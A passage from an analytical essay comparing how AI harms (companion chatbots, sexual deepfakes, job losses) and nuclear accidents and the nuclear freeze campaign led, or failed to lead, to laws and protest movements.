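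The companies still had some success. Several child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it. Newsom signed that bill but on the same day vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them.

New York had already passed a narrower law in May 2025, requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, and it took effect that November. In late October, a Republican and a Democratic US senator introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

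### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered to show a real person doing something they did not do. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her into deepfake nudes, which spread on social media. The same thing happened to girls at a New Jersey high school that month. Berry and one of the New Jersey students, Francesca Mani, campaigned with their mothers for a federal law.

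Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and First Lady Melania Trump later promoted it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

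A victim of a deepfake can blame the person who made it, the app used to make it or the platform that spread it. The American law applies to people who publish the images and to platforms, while the European Union targeted the apps. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. European lawmakers then added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission.

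The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider amendment that took effect on 27 July. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications. An applicant wrongly rejected by such software is unlikely to find out, and even less likely to know the other people it has rejected. The contrast between the ban and the delay fits the theory, although company lobbying and late technical standards may also explain the delay.

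Few people were willing to defend sexual deepfakes, which surely made both laws easier to pass. Meta, TikTok and other large platforms supported the Take It Down Act. The main objections came from civil liberties groups, which feared that people would use the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material. Nearly every US state already had a law against sharing real intimate images, so Congress could extend a familiar idea to fake ones.

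### Jobs

Many more people worry about losing work to AI than will ever live beside a data center. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Jobs were also among the strongest themes in the messages Trippenbach and colleagues tested.

Yet it is hard to find the victims. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month:

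208,000 / 42 ≈ 4,950

American employers usually lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, so companies blamed AI for roughly 0.3% of the total. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. A company that has lost customers may prefer to say it is becoming more efficient, while another may not mention AI because it fears bad publicity. Goldman also estimated that there were 319,000 more construction jobs tied to data centers than the earlier trend implied, so AI's overall effect on employment is unclear.

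HRD America put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, but described hiring as stalled. If AI leads a company to hire fewer entry-level workers, the harm falls on applicants who never learn that the jobs would have existed. They have no former colleagues to organise with and no employer to blame.

People also tend to expect the damage to happen to someone else. In a Pew survey published in 2016, about two-thirds of Americans expected that within 50 years machines would do much of the work humans did, but 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form. Generative AI may have weakened that confidence, since it affects office work that once seemed safe.

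Making people more aware that automation threatens jobs does not necessarily change their politics. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about automation in three survey experiments. The information persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang suggested that workers who lose out to machines may blame immigrants or foreign competition instead. The experiments show only that awareness by itself was not enough to change these views. They predate ChatGPT, and reading a short text is much milder than losing a job.

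Politicians have done little to redirect that blame. Chueri and Törnberg analysed more than 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55% involved adopting or investing in AI, 22% regulating or restricting it, and 21% training. Only 2.3% involved compensation for workers, such as unemployment insurance. Earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, but those parties mostly joined the mainstream right in favouring adoption.

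Hollywood's screenwriters show what can happen when the threat is concentrated and a union already exists. About 11,500 of them went on strike in May 2023, mainly over pay but also over AI. The agreement that ended the strike in September barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-written text as source material. The writers knew which companies might replace them and could stop work together. They won a contract for one occupation rather than a law, and most office workers in the United States have no union to negotiate a similar contract.

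### From the first case to a law

The time it took to pass a law varied widely among the four harms. The table counts from the first case of each harm that received wide attention, and choosing that case involves some judgement.

| Harm | First prominent case | Legal response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Memphis xAI project, June 2024 | New York executive order and New Jersey laws, July 2026 | 25 months |
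| Chatbots and young people | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 12 months |
| Sexual deepfakes, US | Texas and New Jersey school cases, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
| Sexual deepfakes, EU | Grok images, January 2026 | Ban in force July 2026, applying from December | 6 months, or 11 until it applied |
| Jobs | Start of Goldman's count, May 2023 | No comparable US federal law by December 2026 | More than 43 months |

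The data center timeline starts with the announcement of a facility in Memphis, Tennessee, for Elon Musk's company xAI, because Mahoney traces the current struggle largely to the Black-led groups that challenged it. Many towns acted much faster than any state. If the deepfake timeline starts in late 2017, when fake pornographic videos of actresses began to spread online, the Take It Down Act took more than seven years, although Virginia and California passed state laws in 2019. The actresses were identifiable victims too, so concentration alone did not produce a quick federal response. The technology also had to become cheap enough for teenagers to use on their classmates.

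The European ban was the quickest partly because lawmakers could add it to a bill already under discussion, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the Grok images appeared. Similarly, SB 243 had been introduced seven months before the Raines sued.

How much a law takes away from its opponents probably matters too. SB 243 requires warnings and procedures but lets companies keep offering companion chatbots to teenagers, and the large platforms could accept the Take It Down Act. A serious limit on replacing workers with AI would cost employers the savings that led many of them to buy it.

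## Sudden accidents at nuclear reactors

The recent laws on chatbots and deepfakes followed separate cases that built up over months, whereas a reactor accident unfolds within days and much of the world may hear of it at once. Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011) all became internationally famous. Political responses to such accidents have not closely matched the damage. Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody but provoked large protests, and neighbouring countries reacted to Chernobyl in very different ways. This suggests that a sudden harm is not enough by itself to produce political change.

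### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the idea of a focusing event a precise definition in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible later. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time. Asbestos doesn't fit this definition because its harm was slow, and the near miss at Goldsboro doesn't fit because officials knew decades before the public how close the bomb had come to exploding.

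In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and groups often tried to widen or contain the debate.

The effect depended on who was already active in the field. Nuclear power had organised supporters and opponents long before 1979, whereas hurricane victims have no permanent lobby. After Three Mile Island, opponents pointed out that a reactor had melted despite the industry's assurances, and the industry replied that the containment building had kept nearly all the radiation inside. The harm from an oil spill is harder to dispute in this way because anyone can see the dead birds. Three Mile Island was the only major accident at an American commercial reactor,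 so Birkland's conclusions about nuclear power rest largely on one event.

The three accidents differed in almost every respect:

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Very small | The largest from any reactor accident | Roughly a tenth to a sixth of Chernobyl's |
| Deaths | None at the time; perhaps one later cancer | About 30 within months; thousands of later cancers, by most estimates | No early radiation deaths; more than 2,300 from the hardships of the disaster, especially evacuation |
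| Visibility | Nothing to see, but constant news coverage | Secret at first, then measurable across Europe | Explosions on live television |
| Official candour | Confused, contradictory statements | Silence until Sweden detected the fallout | The operator avoided the word "meltdown" for two months |
| Protest | About 200,000 people in New York that September | Large in West Germany, negligible in the Netherlands | Over 200,000 people in Germany within weeks; Japan's largest protests came a year later |
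| Law | Stricter American safety rules | Two treaties within five months | A German phase-out and a non-binding international plan |

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments wrongly showed that the valve was closed. The operators therefore cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted.

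About 2 million people nearby received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. On the usual assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with a 5% chance of a fatal cancer for every 100,000 millirem, the expected number of deaths is

2,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) × 0.05 = 1

About 400,000 of those 2 million people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could find the extra death.

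Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered about 3,400 people, but about 140,000 left.

Nobody could see or feel the radiation from Three Mile Island, so people had to judge the danger by what officials told them. A spokesman for the company that ran the plant promised there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and soon afterwards the regulator announced that one was possible. Many evacuees said they had left because of the conflicting information, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a study written for a Stanford student fellowship. The accident took up 40% of evening television news coverage in the first week. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up that had opened less than two weeks earlier, also drew attention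 to the accident. In one poll, 36% of respondents thought the accident could end in a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce.

Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45%. The accident also seems to have affected a vote in Austin, Texas. The Dickinsonian, a student newspaper, reported that in February nearly 60% of people there had favoured the city's share in a nuclear project. Nine days after the accident began, 49% voted against it, which was not enough to defeat it. The accident may not explain the whole change, because poll respondents and voters are different groups.

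### Suddenly imposed grievances

The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the towns around the plant in *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island* (1981). He called the residents' complaint a "suddenly imposed grievance", meaning one that an event creates almost overnight. McCarthy and Zald had been willing to assume that a society always has enough discontent to support a movement. But protest around Three Mile Island rose sharply within weeks, although the residents were no richer or better connected than before, so the new grievance is the obvious explanation.

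Walsh also found that existing organisations mattered. A group called Three Mile Island Alert had opposed the plant for several years, and it called a rally at the state capitol soon after the accident. A reporter for The Sentinel, a local newspaper, thought the group was plainly not used to organising large events. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) later compared activists from four local protest groups. In two of the communities, recruits were less likely to have joined through established social networks. A sudden grievance can apparently draw people into protest with less help than usual from friends and organisations.

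The Three Mile Island accident did not overcome people's tendency to leave the work to others. Walsh and Warland found in 1983 that most residents who opposed restarting the undamaged reactor gave no time or money to the groups fighting the restart. In 1982 voters in three nearby counties rejected a restart by about two to one, but the referendums were not binding. The reactor reopened in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, supplied more than 800,000 homes until it closed in 2019. For *To Fukushima with love*, Angelique and Culley interviewed 31 opponents who had stayed active for more than three decades.

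### Whether the accident ended American reactor building

The timing of reactor orders and cancellations casts doubt on the common belief that Three Mile Island stopped the growth of nuclear power in the United States. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out that the last order of that era came in 1978, the year before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before the accident, a figure that Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeated.

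Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then slowed to about 3%. A utility that expected 7% growth would have planned for demand to nearly double in ten years, but at 3% it would rise by only about a third. Utilities usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for plants that took many years to build.

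Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from the old goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors on anything like that scale well before the accident. The accident probably did hurt projects already under construction, since new safety rules raised their costs and delayed them. We cannot tell how many of the later cancellations would have happened without it.

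The regulator says the new rules, on matters such as operator training and emergency planning, greatly improved safety. The Stanford study gives less credit to the government's reforms and more to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body that the industry set up for itself in 1979.

### Chernobyl and its neighbours

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept quiet until 28 April, when radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, and Sweden demanded an explanation. Two workers died in the explosion and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people, while other estimates for the whole of Europe run to tens of thousands.

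The Chernobyl accident allows a test of Walsh's idea because it gave many countries a similar grievance in the same week. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), used newspaper reports to count anti-nuclear protests in four of these countries. Protest surged in West Germany and barely changed in the Netherlands. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations. France had slightly more protests than before, but hardly more people took part. Germans marched in Saarbrücken against a French power station that nobody in France was challenging.

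Koopmans and Duyvendak explain the difference by what was already going on in each country:

- **West Germany** was in the middle of a fight over a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. A demonstration there had drawn 80,000 people less than a month before the explosion. The main opposition party already opposed the plant.
- **Switzerland** was about to start building a controversial power station at Kaiseraugst, which gave protesters a target until the government postponed it that October.
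- **The Netherlands** faced an election within weeks, and the government quickly put off a decision on two new reactors. The few rallies drew a few dozen people each.
- **France** had a movement that had shrunk to almost nothing after the Socialists took power in 1981, and every major party supported nuclear power.

Government structure also affected what people heard. The French authorities could claim almost unchallenged that the radioactive clouds had stopped at the border. West Germany's federal government also reassured the public, but state and local governments closed playgrounds and banned the sale of fresh vegetables. Farmers on the German side of one Rhine bridge left their lettuces in the ground, while the French authorities declared very similar lettuces on the other side harmless.

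The comparison is imperfect because West Germany and Switzerland, which had more protesters, also had higher average doses over the first year than France and the Netherlands. But the difference in doses can hardly explain why there was a mass protest at Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany, and none around the Dutch reactors. Nobody had reliable dose figures in the first weeks anyway.

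Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that public opinion followed the movement's success rather than causing it. In the table, which uses their figures, "net opposition" is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The last column compares nuclear power's actual share of electricity in 1988 with the share the government had planned in 1974.

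| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Share of plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |

Public opinion in 1978 was a poor predictor of what governments later built. Belgians were more hostile to nuclear power than Italians or Danes, yet Belgium built more of it than planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stop seeing something as a problem when they have no chance of changing it. This may well be true of France, but Italy is harder to explain this way, because opinion there probably turned against nuclear power before the referendum of November 1987, after which its reactors closed. Seven countries are also too few to establish whether policy shaped opinion or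 opinion shaped policy.

### Why Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people in Japan and cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi. Three reactors melted down. The disaster did no physical damage in Germany, yet within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors offline. On 30 June the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the others in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.

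Much of the groundwork for a German nuclear phase-out was in place before the tsunami. The Social Democrats had called for one in 1986, and in 2002 they and the Greens, governing together, passed a law to carry it out. Merkel's government had weakened that law only in late 2010, by letting reactors run about 12 years longer on average. The day after the tsunami, tens of thousands of people formed a human chain from Stuttgart to a nearby nuclear plant, in a protest that organisers had planned long before. A state election was due there on 27 March, and the Greens won enough votes to lead a German state government for the first time. So when the accident opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, Merkel faced an active movement, a rival party ready to benefit and a policy that officials already knew how to carry out.

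Countries responded very differently to the Fukushima disaster. *Radioactive reversal* (2017), a University of Delaware dissertation, contrasts Germany and much of the rest of Europe, where governments turned against nuclear power, with China, Russia and France, where they did not. Italians voted by 94% against a plan to bring reactors back. China paused new approvals but resumed them in 2012. The number of reactors worldwide rose very slowly, from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

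Japan suffered the accident but never committed permanently to giving up nuclear power. Its reactors went offline one by one for inspections and did not restart, and from late 2013 to August 2015 none was running. By the end of 2024 utilities had restarted 14 of them.

### Two treaties and a voluntary plan

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. One requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other covers emergency help.

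Several conditions made this speed possible. The fallout had crossed borders, so many governments had a direct interest, and its origin was beyond dispute once Moscow admitted the accident. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so Cold War enemies did not have to argue about who should host the talks. The drafters could also work from voluntary guidelines that IAEA experts had written on both subjects in the years after Three Mile Island. That accident had produced no treaty because its effects stayed inside one country.

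The treaties also required little of governments, which had to warn their neighbours of an accident but didn't have to close or rebuild any reactors. By the time of Fukushima, governments had already taken this easy step. The obvious next one was compulsory safety inspection by outsiders, which would have cost money and reduced each government's control over its own plants. The head of the IAEA proposed random inspections in June 2011, but the action plan that governments approved that September left reviews voluntary. Most of the radiation had also blown out over the Pacific, so no neighbour was in the position Sweden had been in after Chernobyl.

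In 2015 Switzerland tried to amend a treaty to make older reactors meet stricter safety goals. The United States and others opposed this, and the result was another non-binding declaration. Fukushima and Chernobyl have the same top rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, so severity alone can't explain why only Chernobyl led to binding agreements.

### How long the alarm lasts

The economist Anthony Downs offered a theory of why public alarm fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

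1. A problem exists, and may be serious, but only experts and a few interest groups are worried.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created earlier often survive.

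Opinion after Fukushima fits the second stage in some countries. In a WIN-Gallup survey of 47 countries in March and April 2011, average support for nuclear power fell from 57% before the accident to 49% after it, and opposition rose from 32% to 43%. The earlier figures rely on people's memories of their previous views, which may be inaccurate. The change also varied widely between countries. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013) compared polls in Britain and Japan and found that British attitudes hardly changed, while the Japanese public largely lost trust in nuclear safety. In the United States, Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later.

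Where alarm did rise, it fell again partly for reasons other than boredom. Goebel, Krekel, Tiefenbach and Ziebarth (2015) followed households in Germany, Switzerland and Britain through long-running surveys. Fukushima made Germans more worried about the environment, but this worry declined after the government announced the closures, particularly among people who lived near the oldest reactors. They may have felt safer. Downs's theory leaves little room for people losing interest because the government has done what they wanted.

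In Japan the change in public opinion lasted more than a decade. An *Asahi Shimbun* poll in February 2023 was the newspaper's first since the 2011 accident to find more people in favour of restarting reactors than against it. By then fuel prices had soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germans changed their minds too. Germany still closed its last reactors in April 2023, as the law required, although 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month said the decision was wrong.

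Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested whether government activity fades along with attention. The study recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the five fields that could be compared, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Those fields did not include energy or the environment, where activity peaked in the 1970s, too late for the data to show what came next. Even so, the German phase-out fits the pattern, since a law passed during a short period of alarm outlasted the alarm by more than a decade.

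### Deaths from closing reactors

A strong political response to a nuclear accident can increase the total harm if what replaces the reactors is more dangerous. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records from power plants to predict how each plant would have run if ten German reactors had not closed between 2011 and 2017. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

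About 900,000 people die in Germany each year, so the extra 1,100 deaths are as hard to find in the statistics as cancers from fallout. No family knows that it lost someone to the phase-out, which helps explain why nobody marched against the coal smoke as they had against the reactors.

To see how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify those deaths, we can use the historical record. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,000 years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radiation, or one per 7,000 reactor-years. Ten reactors would then have a 1 in 700 chance of such an accident each year. For the expected deaths to match, one accident would have to kill

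1,100 × 700 = 770,000 people

This is far more than even high estimates for Chernobyl. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and an accident also makes land uninhabitable and ruins livelihoods. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

More serious objections concern what would have happened otherwise. Germany had planned a phase-out before Fukushima, so the accident caused only the closures that came earlier than they would have under the 2010 policy. The government could also have closed coal plants first, in which case the mistake was the order of closure. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it helped build the political coalition behind wind and solar power. If so, some of the renewable electricity that Jarvis and colleagues took as given would not have existed without the phase-out. The estimate is also uncertain. The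 2019 paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, while the version published in 2022 put it at €3 billion to €8 billion.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines how higher electricity prices affected deaths in Japan. Prices rose by up to 38% in some regions when imported fossil fuel replaced nuclear power. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. Including deaths from air pollution, which they did not count, would raise the total further.

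They concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident, for which they counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The halt's toll in the 21 cities alone was close to the accident's. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths from the hardships of the disaster, although some of those who died had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. Part of the price rise may also have come from a weaker yen and more expensive fuel, which would have affected Japan even with its reactors running, though less severely.

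The evacuation deaths resulted from the response as much as from the accident. Many of the victims were elderly people whom the authorities had hurriedly moved from hospitals and nursing homes, sometimes without medical care on the way. Some evacuation was sensible while nobody knew how much radiation would escape, but frail patients might have been safer staying indoors until proper transport arrived.

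## Fear of a war that had not happened: the nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, millions of people in the United States and Western Europe petitioned, voted and marched against a nuclear war that had not happened. The marches after Chernobyl, by contrast, followed a real accident. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the American and Soviet tests that once put strontium-90 into milk had moved underground two decades earlier. The campaign for a nuclear freeze is therefore one of the best available tests of whether a future catastrophe can mobilise large numbers of people.

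### A freeze on both sides

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American disarmament researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither side would have to give up any weapon it already had. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop by itself. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told these groups that most Americans would agree with them if the demand applied to both countries.

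In November 1980 a freeze resolution won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large military build-up, won the presidency on the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the resolution passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried.

Reagan's officials then gave people new reasons to be afraid. One defence official thought Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and dirt, given "enough shovels to go around" (quoted in Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*). In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans considered nuclear war a real possibility, and 30% rated the chances as good or certain (cited in Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*).

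In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people marched for it in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. Voters rejected it only in Arizona and three of the other places.

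Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, but this figure probably overstates how firm that support was. California's referendum passed with only about 52%, after Reagan had campaigned against it. According to Overpeck, polls showed that about as many people doubted the Soviet Union would honour a freeze as supported one. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but amendments had made it vague. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one.

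Some supporters also had a more immediate complaint about jobs and government spending. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, points out that unemployment rose from 7.2% to 10.8% in the two years after December 1980, while Reagan cut social programmes and planned to double the defence budget. The theme of the New York march was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". But polls showed as much support for the freeze in 1983, when unemployment was falling, as in 1982, so the recession can't explain all of that support.

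### New missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. It planned 108 Pershing II missiles for West Germany and 464 cruise missiles for bases in five countries. NATO also offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles.

European campaigners could name the places where the missiles would go, such as Greenham Common in England and Comiso in Sicily. People living near a base had reason to think the Soviet Union would attack it early in a war. Women set up a protest camp at Greenham Common in September 1981, and about 30,000 women surrounded the base in December 1982. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* describes how an appeal by the historian E. P. Thompson and others helped connect the national campaigns. By one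 estimate, five million people joined antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983. The first missiles still arrived that November, although the Dutch government put off its decision until 1985.

Opponents of the MX, a new long-range missile, achieved more in Congress than supporters of a general freeze did. Unlike the freeze movement, they had a specific site to defend. The government wanted to move the missiles around a huge area of Utah and Nevada, and local opposition helped to defeat that plan. Congress also had to vote on money for the MX, and in December 1982 it withheld funds for production. According to Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983), no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. The administration eventually got 50 of the 200 missiles it had wanted.

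### A bomb on the audience's own city

Campaigners made nuclear war tangible by describing what one bomb would do to the place where their audience lived. They drew circles on a local map to show how far the damage would reach. As a rough rule, the distance at which the blast destroys houses grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. A one-megaton bomb is about 67 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so the distance is

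67^(1/3) ≈ 4

times as great. If houses collapsed up to a mile from the explosion at Hiroshima, they would collapse up to about four miles away, over an area 16 times as large. Anyone could check whether their home or their children's school was inside the circle.

Doctors described the casualties a nuclear war would cause. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a medical group, made a short film about a nuclear attack on San Francisco, *The Last Epidemic*, which freeze groups showed across the country. A favourite argument was that hospitals could not treat all the burn victims. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that one bomb on Detroit could injure hundreds of thousands of people, while the entire country had at most about 2,000 specialised burn beds. Survivors of the atomic bombings also testified. Senji Yamaguchi, who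 had been badly burned at Nagasaki, addressed the United Nations in June 1982.

In April 1982 an educational campaign called Ground Zero Week organised talks, films and vigils in 650 communities. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth*, published that spring, argued that a nuclear war could end the human species.

In October 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues publicised their theory of nuclear winter, which offered a scientific argument for something close to Schell's conclusion. They argued that smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, temperatures inland fell to about −23°C. Crops would fail, and people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit. A country might therefore ruin itself by attacking, even if its enemy never fired back, and makeshift shelters would not help. Later models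 that better accounted for ocean heat predicted less severe cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests.

Sagan presented the theory of nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, before the full paper appeared in *Science*. But the theory can't explain the rise of the freeze movement, because the New York march and the state referendums had taken place a year or more earlier. The maps and the doctors' talks came early enough to have helped, but nobody compared towns that had heard such talks with similar towns that had not, so we don't know how many people the talks persuaded to take part.

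### *The Day After*

Researchers studied the effects of *The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. In the film, nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City, and survivors in the nearby town of Lawrence die of radiation sickness. About 100 million Americans watched it, including more than half of all adults.

Freeze groups got advance copies of the film and organised viewing parties. Conservatives feared it would cause panic. The National Education Association issued its first warning to parents about a programme, according to a University of Chicago thesis by Powell. Yet the telephone helplines set up for distressed viewers were mostly quiet.

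Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed people nationwide by telephone before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They also looked at how many people contacted politicians, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They concluded that the film had neither transformed opinions on nuclear arms nor started a new movement. The one surprise was a change in Reagan's favour. Feldman and Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, also found only modest effects on political attitudes.

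Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reported larger changes. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But they had also become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, less eager to survive one and less confident that they could do anything to prevent one.

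These results are compatible, because a film can make people think more about nuclear war without changing which policy they prefer. Support for a freeze was also already so high that it had little room to rise. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak's study as evidence that films can mobilise the public. The study is good evidence that the subject became more salient, but it measured people's intentions, not their actions.

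Many of the changes also occurred in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggested that the publicity had affected them too. Other news may also have caused the changes. In the same week, the West German parliament approved the new missiles and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks about them.

People's existing opinions affected how they reacted to the film. A television news programme interviewed two politically active families, who agreed that the film was an argument against the government's nuclear policy. The family that supported a freeze thought it would make people less complacent, while the other called it propaganda. Existing opinions may also have affected how Republicans who lived near Californian wildfires reacted to the fires.

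### Did the protests change Reagan's policy?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the American missiles that Europeans had protested against and the SS-20s. President George H. W. Bush later credited American strength, and said "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner uses interviews with Reagan's officials to argue that they did listen.

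In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, ran a group that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. These responses show that the White House was worried, but not that it changed its weapons policy.

The best evidence for Wittner's case concerns the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel new American missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. Several officials said that the European protests had prompted the offer, and one, Thomas Graham, said its purpose was to make the talks fail. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that the deal also limit American missile defences. By then the United States could hardly withdraw an offer that some officials had meant as public relations.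 Secretary of State George Shultz thought that withdrawing it would be "political dynamite".

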